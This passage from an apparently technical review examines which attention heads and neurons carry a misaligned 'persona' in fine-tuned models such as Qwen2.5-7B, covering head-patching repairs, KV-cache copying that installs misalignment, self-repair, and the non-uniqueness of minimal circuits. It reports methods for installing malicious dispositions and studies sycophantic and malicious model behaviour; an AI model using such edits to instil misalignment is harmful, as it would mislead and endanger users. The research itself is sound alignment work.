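All these experiments add a vector to the residual stream or remove one from it. They do not show which components put the persona there (writers) or which ones act on it (readers).

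The weights that install a persona can look unrelated to the direction that carries it, so a search for weights that point along that direction can miss them. In one of Nadaf's experiments, the matrices that write to the residual stream could not change along the persona subspace during fine-tuning. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This may be because some neurons already write along the subspace, so training only has to make them fire more often, which it can do by changing an earlier layer in an unrelated direction. The part of the final weight change that lay within the subspace was only 0.3% of the change's total size, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment in any of the three models.

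For readers, part of the answer can be calculated. Suppose we add a vector $s$ to the residual stream at every token. A head's attention weights add up to one, so if it keeps attending to the same tokens, its output changes, apart from a scaling factor, by the fixed vector

$$(s \odot \gamma)\, W_{OV} ,$$

where $\gamma$ holds the learned scales of the layer's normalisation and $W_{OV}$ is the head's combined value and output matrix. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) computed these vectors for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and translated them into the words they make more likely. Some heads promoted the same words whichever method had produced the steering vector, while others differed between methods.

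The formula gives a nonzero result for almost every head, because a head's value matrix in Qwen2.5-7B reads 128 directions out of 3,584 and a steering vector nearly always overlaps with them at least slightly. The formula also omits changes in where the head attends. So it can rank heads as candidate readers, but it can't show which of them the persona depends on.

One could find that out by adding the vector, restoring a single head's output to its unsteered value and measuring how much of the trait disappears. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) ran a related test on steering vectors trained to improve reasoning, withholding the vector from one head at a time. For one of these vectors, no single head explained the contribution of its attention layer, and a vector trained directly on the residual stream after attention worked just as well. Either several heads acted together, or the vector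 did not need attention in that layer.

The three heads that steered Qwen2.5-7B so effectively write to the persona direction, since *Steering at the Source* selected them by what they add to it at layer 20. There may be far more heads and neurons that read the direction in later layers. Testing the 392 heads after layer 14 one at a time, with a forced-choice score on 250 prompts, would take 98,000 forward passes. That is feasible, but testing heads one at a time would miss those that can substitute for each other in reading the direction.

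## Removing and installing misalignment after fine-tuning

Researchers can test whether a set of components removes misalignment by copying its activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, and whether a set installs misalignment by copying them the other way. Two experiments from 2026 tested removal with small sets of attention heads, and both greatly reduced harmful answers. Neither tested installation in generated text, although one led to the claim that misalignment is easy to remove and hard to install.

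### A repair with 17 heads

The first experiment, from August 2026, used versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had been trained on bad medical advice, from the collection of Turner and colleagues. The researcher who ran it calls it exploratory, and it used only one random seed.

The search divided Qwen2.5-7B into 1,008 units, made up of 784 heads and 224 blocks of neurons. It split the 18,944 neurons in each layer into eight blocks of 2,368. The search had four steps and worked by patching outputs from the original model into the fine-tuned one.

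1. Rank all units by how much the adapter changed their weights, which takes no forward passes, and keep the top 200.
2. Patch each of these alone and measure how far the model's preference moves towards the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions. Keep only the units that stand well clear of the rest.
3. Test the survivors on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, as a capability check.
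4. Add the remaining units one at a time, starting with the best. Keep a unit if it improves the whole set's score and the science score stays above a limit.

The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. It chose no blocks of neurons, although it did choose some when the target was sycophancy.

The researcher then had each version of the model answer 36 medical questions that the search had not used. A judge model graded the answers without being told which version had written them. The table also includes an edit based on a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once to find features that only one of them has.

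| Version of the model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for caution | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| One crosscoder feature edited | 1 | 4 | 31 |

With 36 questions, the standard error on 27 safe answers is about 2.6 answers, so we can't tell the repaired model from the original. Accuracy on ARC-Easy stayed at 100% after the repair.

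The comparison with removing a single direction is less fair than it looks. The repair brings in 128 new numbers per head, or 2,176 in total, at every token, and computing them requires running a full copy of the original model alongside. Removing a direction uses one fixed vector throughout, so it uses far less information about how a safe model would answer.

The evidence that these particular heads matter comes from the multiple-choice test. Patching them raised the preference for safe answers by 8.0 logits (the raw scores behind the model's probabilities), compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But it also moved the science score by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so the heads affect more than medical advice. The judge did not grade answers from a model with random heads patched. All 36 questions were medical, so the result shows that patching removed a habit in the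 area where the model learned it, but we don't know whether malicious answers on other subjects disappeared too.

### Heads the adapter hardly changed

The units whose weights the adapter had changed most were not the ones with the largest effect. The rank correlation between weight change and effect size was −0.167.

The first step of the search discarded 808 units based on the size of their weight change. If that size doesn't predict a unit's effect, some of the best units may have been discarded. A smaller set could exist among them, so the 17 heads are at most an upper limit on the minimum.

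The researcher proposes that fine-tuning built no new mechanism and only changed the balance between existing ones. Consistent with this, the crosscoder found no feature that belonged to the fine-tuned model alone, and the two models had the same most likely next token 83% of the time on questions unrelated to medicine. But a simpler explanation for the low correlation is that a head's output also reflects changes in earlier layers. Patching heads in layers 12 to 19 may therefore stop a change partway through the network without showing where it began. Copying the heads' weights instead of their outputs, as suggested earlier, would distinguish between the two explanations.

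It is also unclear what the adapter changed. The researcher describes it as a rank-one adapter on the feed-forward output matrices, but such an adapter would not have changed any head's weights, so few if any heads should have made the shortlist of 200. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes two adapter set-ups for a 14B model, one with a single rank-one adapter and one with rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) attribute a rank-32 recipe covering all linear matrices to Turner and colleagues. The repaired model probably used this rank-32 set-up.

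The first repair of Llama barely improved its answers. The search stopped after five units because the limit on the science score, which the researcher had set for Qwen, left it almost no room in Llama. After trying 13 settings, the researcher loosened the limit, and the search stopped at 14 units. The repaired Llama answered 19 of 30 medical questions safely, up from 3, while the original Llama answered 24 safely. On the same questions, the repaired Qwen answered 25 safely and the original Qwen 22.

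The same search on the same model can return five units or 14 depending on how much capability loss it allows, so comparing the sizes of two removal sets makes little sense unless both searches used an equivalent tolerance. Removing the limit altogether scored no better than loosening it, which suggests that the larger set did little damage.

### Five heads in three fine-tunes

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether models trained on different kinds of bad advice depend on the same heads. They trained three adapters, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 576 heads (36 layers of 16).

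For each fine-tuned model, they computed a misalignment direction $v$ from 50 pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned. They then copied one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, at every token of the prompt. The score of head $H$ is

$$R(H) = \cos(h_{H}, v) - \cos(h, v),$$

where $h$ is the original model's residual stream after layer 23, at the last token of the prompt, and $h_H$ is the same vector after the copy. They chose layer 23 because the shift from the original to the fine-tuned model was large there in all three cases. The score therefore measures how far a single head moves the original model towards misalignment before it has written a word.

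Three heads were among the top five for every fine-tune, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because three random lists of five from the 368 eligible heads would all share even one head only about once in a thousand draws. All the top heads were in layers 17 to 22, but even random lists drawn from just the 96 heads in those layers would all share one in only about 1% of cases.

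That doesn't prove that the heads are specific to misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir used the same answer pairs, from the medical model, for all three directions, which could make the rankings more alike. Some heads may also change a lot after any fine-tuning. They could have tested this by ranking the heads of a fourth model, which they trained on good medical advice, but they report no such ranking. They did restore the five medical heads in that model, which changed its preference between aligned and misaligned answers by only 0.004.

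In their main test, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model at every token, to see whether this would remove misalignment from the answers the model wrote. They collected 16 answers to each of nine prompts. As controls, they used ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the top five.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
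|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five chosen heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads restored, average of ten sets | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Every chosen set did better than all ten of its random sets, and the share of coherent answers rose slightly. The medical result is the weakest. Random heads produce about a third of the drop, and the chosen heads did better than them by 10.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.2. With only nine prompts, a few unusual questions could change these figures a lot.

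The control is better than the one for the 17-head repair because it uses generated text. The questions are also outside the training domains, so the test measures something closer to a persona than to a medical habit. The five heads are 0.9% of the heads in this model, compared with 2.2% for the 17 heads in Qwen2.5-7B, but the five removed less of the behavior.

Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether the three shared heads have the same function in each fine-tuned model. They replaced these heads' outputs in one model with those from another, while both processed the same fixed answers. Depending on the pair of models, the replacement outputs recovered 59% to 119% of the effect that the model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. This is some of the better evidence that different fine-tunes share a mechanism, although the same edit might have less effect on answers the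 model writes itself.

Haseeb and Tahir say that their test does not show that the set of heads is complete or minimal. They used a fixed cutoff of five heads and tested the three shared heads only on fixed answers. The other heads may be unnecessary, or adding a sixth may remove much of the remaining misalignment.

### The claim that installing is harder

The researcher who made the 17-head repair concluded that the method can remove misalignment from a model but can't install it in a good one. The evidence that it can't install misalignment comes from a different edit, which adds a single direction, the average difference between the two models' activations on medical prompts. Adding this direction to the original model at layer 15, at half the size of the activations there, lowered the model's preference for safe multiple-choice answers from +25.1 to −0.2. A random vector of the same size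 left it at +19.9. By this score, the direction had installed the bad behavior.

The answers that the models wrote to 15 questions gave a different picture.

| Model and edit | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

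If the two added vectors had the same effect on safety, a gap as large as 9 against 12 would appear by chance about 40% of the time. The forced-choice score was badly misleading. The fine-tuned model with the cautious system prompt scored +12.7 on a similar test, far better than −0.2. Yet only 28% of its written answers were safe, compared with 60% for the original model with the direction added.

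But these results are weak evidence that installing is harder than removing. Removing the direction from the fine-tuned model gained five safe answers, and adding it to the original model lost five. Some of that loss was general damage, since the random vector also lost two, but 15 questions are too few to establish a difference that small. The large contrast appears only when we compare removal with 17 heads to installation with one direction. A fair comparison would copy the same 17 heads from the fine-tuned model into the original. The experiment didn't include this reverse patch, so the claim that the heads can't corrupt a clean model is untested. The researcher acknowledges that a successful reverse patch would change the conclusion.

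Haseeb and Tahir came closer because they copied heads from the fine-tuned model into the original. On ten held-out prompts, copying all five chosen heads from the medical fine-tune moved the original model towards the misalignment direction by 0.0164, which is 22% of the full difference between the two models (0.0761). For the financial and sports fine-tunes, the shares were 48% and 52%, compared with 3% to 5% for a random set of heads. A few heads can therefore supply up to about half of the shift in direction. But Haseeb and Tahir measured this change in geometry at the end of the prompt and did not let the patched model write answers, so we don't know whether it would have become misaligned.

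### Copying the key-value cache

Loos and Eberle ran the closest experiment to the missing test, but they copied a different part of the model, the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens as the model writes. In an ordinary transformer, earlier tokens can affect later ones only through this cache. Loos and Eberle gave one model the cache of another and let the receiving model choose each new token with its own weights. They compared copying the cache for every prompt token except the last, for the whole prompt, and for the whole prompt plus the answer so far.

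Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the original model never did. When given the largest amount of the fine-tuned model's cache, the original gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, two thirds of the fine-tuned rate, even though only the original's weights were used to generate the answers. Giving the fine-tuned model the original's cache for the prompt removed the misalignment completely.

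Copying activations into a clean model of the same kind that the 17-head repair used can therefore install this misalignment. But the copy covers all 112 sets of keys and values in the model, or 28,672 numbers per token, so it gives only a loose upper limit on the size of the smallest set that can install it.

The experiment also gives better evidence than either study of heads for an asymmetry between removal and installation, because it makes the same edit in both directions. When Loos and Eberle copied the prompt's cache without its last token, they could remove misalignment from Qwen, but they needed a larger copy to install it. They also trained sycophancy, as a habit of endorsing false claims about geography, and both removing and installing it depended on the larger copies.

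Loos and Eberle found that some tokens matter far more than others. They extended the copy one token at a time and measured how close the receiving model's predictions came to the other model's. The largest jumps came at tokens of the system prompt and chat template, which are the same in every training example, and for misalignment especially at the last token of the prompt. They also report that Zhao and colleagues restored alignment in misaligned models by copying the original's cache only for tokens before the user's question. This suggests looking for a small set of positions as well as heads. However, the measure compares predictions on a fixed text, so a jump at one token doesn't guarantee a change in behavior.

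Ustaomeroglu and Qu found something similar in the model whose misalignment had returned despite their penalty. About 32% of its answers were misaligned, and this rate fell when they replaced its activations on the prompt with those of the original model. They describe the result as weak but consistent evidence. Both findings may help explain why repairing heads in the middle layers works so well. If training changes how the model represents the prompt, heads have to carry that change to the tokens of the answer.

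The original model never correctly extracted records into a required format, even with the cache of a model trained to do so. Loos and Eberle suggest that the cache mostly activates behavior that the receiving model can already produce. This agrees with Beckmann and Butlin's view that the malicious dispositions existed before fine-tuning.

### Why the two directions might differ

The researcher behind the 17-head repair thinks the adapter explains the asymmetry. The original weights stay frozen under the adapter, so the safe behavior is still there but overridden. A repair can restore it, whereas an attack on the original model has no suppressed behavior to restore. If so, a model whose weights had all changed would be much harder to repair.

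The evidence so far gives this only limited support. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model, and projecting out one direction roughly halved its misaligned answers. Loos and Eberle also fully fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, which made 5% to 8% of answers misaligned. Using the original model's cache for the prompt reduced this to at most 2%. A substantial repair therefore doesn't require frozen weights, though the adapters did allow a complete one.

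How strongly training changes the model may matter more than which weights it changes. Loos and Eberle tested this with a simpler behavior than misalignment, always answering in German. At their usual learning rate, giving an adapter-trained Qwen the original model's cache removed the behavior completely. At ten times that rate, 64% of answers were still in German after the same swap. Full fine-tuning gave results like those of an adapter trained at about eight times the learning rate. Misalignment showed the same tendency, but less clearly.

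A simple example shows how this could produce an asymmetry in either direction. Suppose the safe answer scores 5, and fine-tuning raises the unsafe answer's score from 0 through 12 components that contribute equally. The model gives whichever answer scores higher.

| Contribution of each component | Unsafe score after training | Components to restore for a repair | Components to copy for an installation |
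|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

After light training, the unsafe answer scores only slightly higher than the safe one, so undoing a few changes removes the misalignment, but installing it takes nearly all of them. After heavier training, installing it takes fewer components than removing it. This explanation does not depend on frozen weights or on how the components work, and it fits Haseeb and Tahir's results. Restoring five heads removed 41% to 75% of the misaligned answers, while copying the same heads into the original model produced only 22% to 52% of the shift in direction.

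The effect of a steering vector can depend on the strength the researcher chooses. As Nadaf added more of the persona subspace to a clean model, misaligned answers rose from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%. A test at only one of the lower strengths would have suggested that installation had failed. The direction in the 15-question test was judged in written answers at only one strength.

### Narrow habits and broad personas

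The failed installation still seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' steering of GPT-4o, its replication in open models, and Turner and colleagues' rank-one adapters, which all installed misalignment with very small edits. Part of the explanation may be that the edits were meant to install different behaviors. The 15-question test used a direction from medical prompts and measured bad medical advice, while the others measured malice across many subjects.

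*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) reports that general and narrow misalignment are separate solutions to the same training problem, each with its own linear representation. Fine-tuning finds the general solution by default because it fits the data better and is more robust to perturbations. Learning the narrow solution requires a penalty for changing the model's other behavior. The general direction also has more influence on text like that in pretraining, so it probably brings out a character the model already has. A narrow habit, such as giving bad doses, may have no such character behind it.

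Another experiment by Drake and Eberstadt provides some evidence for this. They added the direction from their medical model to a version of Qwen2.5 without instruction tuning and saw a clear effect only at the highest strength. But that version could not express misalignment coherently in any case, which may explain the weak result.

Another difference is that Wang and colleagues chose latents by testing which ones caused misalignment, whereas the direction in the 15-question test was just the average difference between two models. Most of the hand-picked latents in the replication had no effect, so it is not surprising that one untested direction did little.

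Model size probably matters as well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and the misalignment tended to be more severe in larger models ($r = 0.67$). The replication of the latent results shows the same pattern, and its best single latent for Qwen2.5-7B made only 16% of answers misaligned. At that rate, we would expect two or three misaligned answers out of 15, and adding the direction to Qwen2.5-7B produced two. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but the failed installation may not conflict with the successful ones.

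Installation may also require two changes at once. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the work on the toxic persona, describes features of the normal assistant as protective. If these features stay active in the original model, adding a bad direction may not be enough unless they are also weakened. Fine-tuning can both add the direction and weaken the features, while a repair may need to undo only one of these changes. In the earlier example with components A, B and C, removal likewise took one component and installation took two.

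### Suppressed or removed

A repaired model may still be able to take on the persona as easily as before. Nadaf tested this by projecting the persona subspace out of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, then adding increasing amounts of the same subspace to the activations. The edited model began to prefer misaligned answers at the same dose as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to remove. In another test, a trigger prompt was enough to bring the preference back.

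Neither study of heads included a test like this. Their patches leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged, so the misalignment returns once the original model stops supplying activations. Even a perfect repair would only make the fine-tuned model behave like the original, and injections like Nadaf's can make an original model misaligned. None of these sets has been shown to be a removal set by Li and colleagues' definition, which requires that no instruction can bring the persona out. They are removal sets only for the questions and thresholds in each experiment.

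### An experiment that could decide

Haseeb and Tahir's models are well suited to the missing test because the fine-tunes, ranked heads, random sets of heads and judge already exist. The test would involve running a fine-tuned model alongside the original, copying the outputs of its five top-ranked heads into the original at every token, and letting the original write the answers. Comparing these answers with those produced using ten random sets of heads would show whether the top heads install misalignment. If they don't, more heads could be added in order of rank until the original's rate of misaligned answers reaches a fixed share of the fine-tuned model's, say half. Restoring heads in the fine-tuned model until its rate falls by half would give the number of heads needed for removal.

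Repeating this at several learning rates, with both adapters and full fine-tuning, would help distinguish between the explanations. If repair is easy because adapters leave the original weights frozen, full fine-tuning should require a much larger removal set, even when the training is equally strong. If the strength of the training matters instead, stronger training should make the removal set larger and the installation set smaller with either method. The questions should cover both medicine and unrelated subjects, because a set of heads could install bad medical advice without changing the rest of the model's character.

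## Why a small set is hard to prove minimal

Such an experiment would show how many heads from one ranked list are enough to remove or install misalignment. A different set might do the same with fewer heads, and the complexity results on circuit search suggest that there are far too many sets to try them all. How models respond to edits and how researchers measure the response also make minimality hard to prove. Most of the evidence comes from simpler tasks than personas, so we can't assume it all carries over.

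### Compensation for an ablated component

A leave-one-out test assumes that removing one component doesn't change how the rest of the model behaves. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found a counterexample in factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect to compensate. This makes it unclear which layer should count as responsible for the answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several model families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and some ablations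 even improved the prediction. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the normalisation before the output, which scales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the normalisation enlarges what is left.

Backup heads in GPT-2's circuit for names can mislead a search for the smallest set. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. The model's margin between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of repair in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, after the ablation of ten heads. Other components supplied 0.51 of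 this by contributing more to the answer, and heads that normally suppress the answer supplied 0.32 by suppressing it less. The remaining 0.14 or so came from the normalisation.

Ablating heads one at a time barely identifies the eight backups. It ranked a backup above an ordinary head 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every such score taken from the intact model. Their remedy is to score each component $u$ twice, with the known set $S$ in place and with it removed:

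$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ intact}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the output when $u$ is ablated. This ranked a backup above an ordinary head 94% of the time. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

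The method could extend the searches for persona heads with little compute. After restoring the five heads that Haseeb and Tahir found, a researcher could rescore the other 571 heads in their model with 1,144 runs per prompt. But the evidence for the method is weaker outside the name task. Across twelve further tests, the score's rank correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used the method in eight other models to complete circuits of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The heads it chose worked better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the model's next induction heads in only five.

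Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing wakes up after an ablation. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons gradually. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the signal has its normal value, at $-1$ it has the value for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

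$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. It constantly opposes the core signal, and weakening the signal reduces this opposition. Of 81 later components that write words about truth or falsity, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The backup heads in GPT-2 already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, so they were never fully dormant, and a contribution that grows as the main signal weakens has a negative slope. When Ahmad and colleagues tested the name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The difference matters because slightly weakening the core signal would reveal a counterweight, while a fully dormant backup might show up only after the signal is removed completely.

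Neither study involved a persona, and both scored single tokens instead of whole replies. However, *Steering at the Source* and Kim and Choi both found heads that push against a trait, so a persona may well have such heads too. The search that produced the 17-head repair would have missed most backups because it discarded every unit that had little effect on its own.

### Several sets that work equally well

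Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a behaviour has only one circuit in networks small enough to search completely. They ran every possible part of a network that computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 85 parts computed the function perfectly on their own. Each of these had 536 valid interpretations on average, meaning ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that matched its activations. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one interpretation.

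These counts overstate the problem for minimal sets, because the 85 circuits can include large ones that contain smaller working ones. Méloux and colleagues still found that choosing the sparsest circuit would not single out one explanation. But networks they trained on several functions at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four functions. A language model learns many tasks, so its circuits may be less interchangeable than those of a toy network. The researchers accept that their results may not apply to large models, but say that someone would have to show why the problem disappears.

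*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines non-uniqueness in a language model as strong if two circuits both perform a task nearly as well as the full model but share few connections. There are signs of instability in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work on the name task in which different sentence templates led to systematically different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the data or the search settings produced very different circuits. They attribute this partly to components' effects varying a lot between inputs and partly to noise from fast approximations.

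Two searches can return different sets because the model has several working sets or because the searches are noisy. Testing every returned set on the same new prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If all the sets work, the model has several, and if most fail, noise is the more likely explanation.

Non-uniqueness doesn't matter if the aim is only to control the model, because any small set that works will do. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic reply. The minimum size is also a single number, even when many sets share it. Non-uniqueness is a problem for the claim that certain heads are *the* heads for a persona, but it doesn't contradict the claim that three heads are enough.

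### Overlap between circuits for different tasks

A removal set may also work because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the units that ranked in the top 10% by attribution score on at least half of 1,000 examples of that task. They then compared the damage to each task from ablating its own circuit with the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

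The table shows results for two attribution methods. EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between two activations, and RelP replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The last column is the extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from ablating the task's own circuit.

| Unit | Method | Share of an example's circuit that recurs | Extra loss from own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
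| Heads and feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks were stable across examples, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

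The result applies only partly to the persona sets. In Llama-3.2-3B, six circuits for different tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole feed-forward blocks. A set of five or 17 heads contains no such blocks and is a much smaller part of the model. Finer units also tend to overlap less. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits by their connections and found a median overlap of 0.11 between tasks, where 1 means identical circuits. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) selected 5% of a model's weights for each dataset. The selections overlapped by 13% to 18%, compared with 5% by chance.

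Li and Subramani's test reveals a gap in the usual controls. If a chosen set of heads lowers malice more than random heads do, the set may still matter for any style of writing, not malice in particular. A better control would also compare the set with sets found for other personas. *Steering at the Source* gives a reason to expect overlap between these sets, since the same heads ranked highest for malice, flattery and jokes.

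### Reading a trait and causing it

The researcher who did the 17-head repair also searched for the units responsible for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researcher used a probe at each layer to detect whether a system prompt had switched the trait on, and the probe worked best at layer 21. Someone using only these probes would probably have edited the late layers.

Damaging the model gave a different result. Sycophancy was the share of forced-choice questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic option, and the control was accuracy on ARC-Easy science questions. Compressing layer 19 to 2 bits per weight lowered sycophancy from 97% to 55%, but ARC-Easy accuracy also fell by 17 points. Compressing only the feed-forward part of layer 18 lowered sycophancy to 44% and ARC-Easy accuracy by 25 points. Switching off whole attention layers had the most specific effect at layer 14,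 where sycophancy fell by 25 points more than ARC-Easy accuracy.

A greedy search then found twelve units: nine heads in layers 10 to 16 and three blocks of neurons. Setting their outputs to zero lowered sycophancy from 97% to 78% and the control from 98% to 95%. The drop in sycophancy is larger than sampling noise, since the standard error on the 78% is about 3.4 points with about 150 questions. But 78% is still well above the 50% that a model with no preference would score. Zeroing the twelve units weakens the trait, but they would not count as a removal set under a strict threshold.

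The distance between the layer where a probe best reads the feature and the layers where interventions change it also depends on the test. The compression results are only two or three layers from the best probe, while the nine heads are five to eleven layers before it. The researcher's untested explanation is that late layers contain a readout of machinery the model had before instruction tuning. This would resemble the pattern for personality traits, which separated most clearly in late layers even though edits to middle layers had more effect.

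### Effects on traits outside the search

The three units with the highest sycophancy scores in this search were all heads in layer 0. The model still passed the science check when each one was ablated, but its agreeableness fell from 99% to 51%, 57% and 82%. Heads in the first layer affect the input to every later layer, so these side effects are unsurprising. The search rejected the three heads only because it tracked agreeableness as well as capability.

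Using a single set of 17 units to weaken sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together also raised three traits that the researcher had not targeted. The rise was visible only because the search tracked those traits too.

| Trait | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97% | 75% |
| Agreeableness | 99% | 87% |
| Conscientiousness | 95% | 74% |
| Psychopathy | 9% | 35% |
| Narcissism | 20% | 36% |
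| Machiavellianism | 14% | 26% |

The researcher thinks the polite assistant character suppresses the darker traits, which fits OpenAI's finding that features of the normal assistant protect against misalignment. But every score in the table moved towards 50%, which we would also expect if the edit had weakened all the model's preferences. The control lost 7 points as well. The experiment used one model, one seed and about 150 forced-choice questions per trait, so the results can't distinguish a darker character from weaker preferences. Written replies would be a better test.

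### Locating a trait and editing it

A component that clearly causes a trait may not be the best one to edit. Li and Subramani connect their results to work by Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that the layer where tracing locates a fact does not predict where editing that fact works best. Tracing restores an activation and measures whether the answer comes back, while editing changes the weights. Information can pass through one layer but be easier to change in another.

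For personas, locating a feature seems to predict where edits will work when researchers use similar methods for both. Haseeb and Tahir copied outputs between models both to rank heads and to repair them, and their top heads did better than random ones. In *Steering at the Source*, zeroing heads had little effect in layers 18 and 24, where steering had also done little.

The evidence is less encouraging when the methods differ. In the model with the 17-head repair, the size of a unit's weight change did not predict the effect of patching it. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the output matrices along the persona subspace, but misalignment still appeared. A direct counterpart to Hase and colleagues' work would be to rank heads by patching, then retrain equal numbers of high-ranked and low-ranked heads to remove the persona. If both groups worked equally well, knowing a persona's heads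 would be of little help in finding the smallest weight edit that removes it.

### Dependence on the baseline and the score

The heads or neurons that a search selects can also depend on what replaces their outputs. Zhang and Nanda raised this problem for activation patching in 2024, and Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale helps explain it. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the original statement and on its opposite, and $\Delta$ is the opposite value minus the original one, then replacing the neuron's output with $v$ gives a dose of

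$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of $-2$, which is past the $-1$ that matches the false statement. On the false statement, the same edit gives a dose of $+2$ and strengthens the correct signal. Setting the neuron to the average of 2 gives a dose of 0 in both cases. If the two values were 3 and 2.9, zeroing the neuron on the true statement would give a dose of $-59$. Zero ablation therefore changes the signal by a different amount on each prompt, and a ranking based on it mixes a component's importance with the size of the dose.

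Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions about consistency and specificity when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation. But changing the attribution method changed the circuits a lot. For the same task, component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

Which set looks best also depends on the score used to judge it. Gong and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that picks the heads with the largest effects after the main heads are gone. Adding the simpler method's heads to the circuit brought its response closer to the full model's, with a gap of 0.18 compared with 0.24. But ablating those heads was a worse match for the effect of ablating the known backups. The margin was off by 1.71, compared with 0.99 for their method and 1.24 for random heads.

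For the medical fine-tune, a cautious system prompt got a slightly better multiple-choice score than three safe example answers, although the examples led to more than twice as many safe written replies. A greedy search guided by the multiple-choice score could misrank its options in the same way at every step.

### Measuring a small contribution

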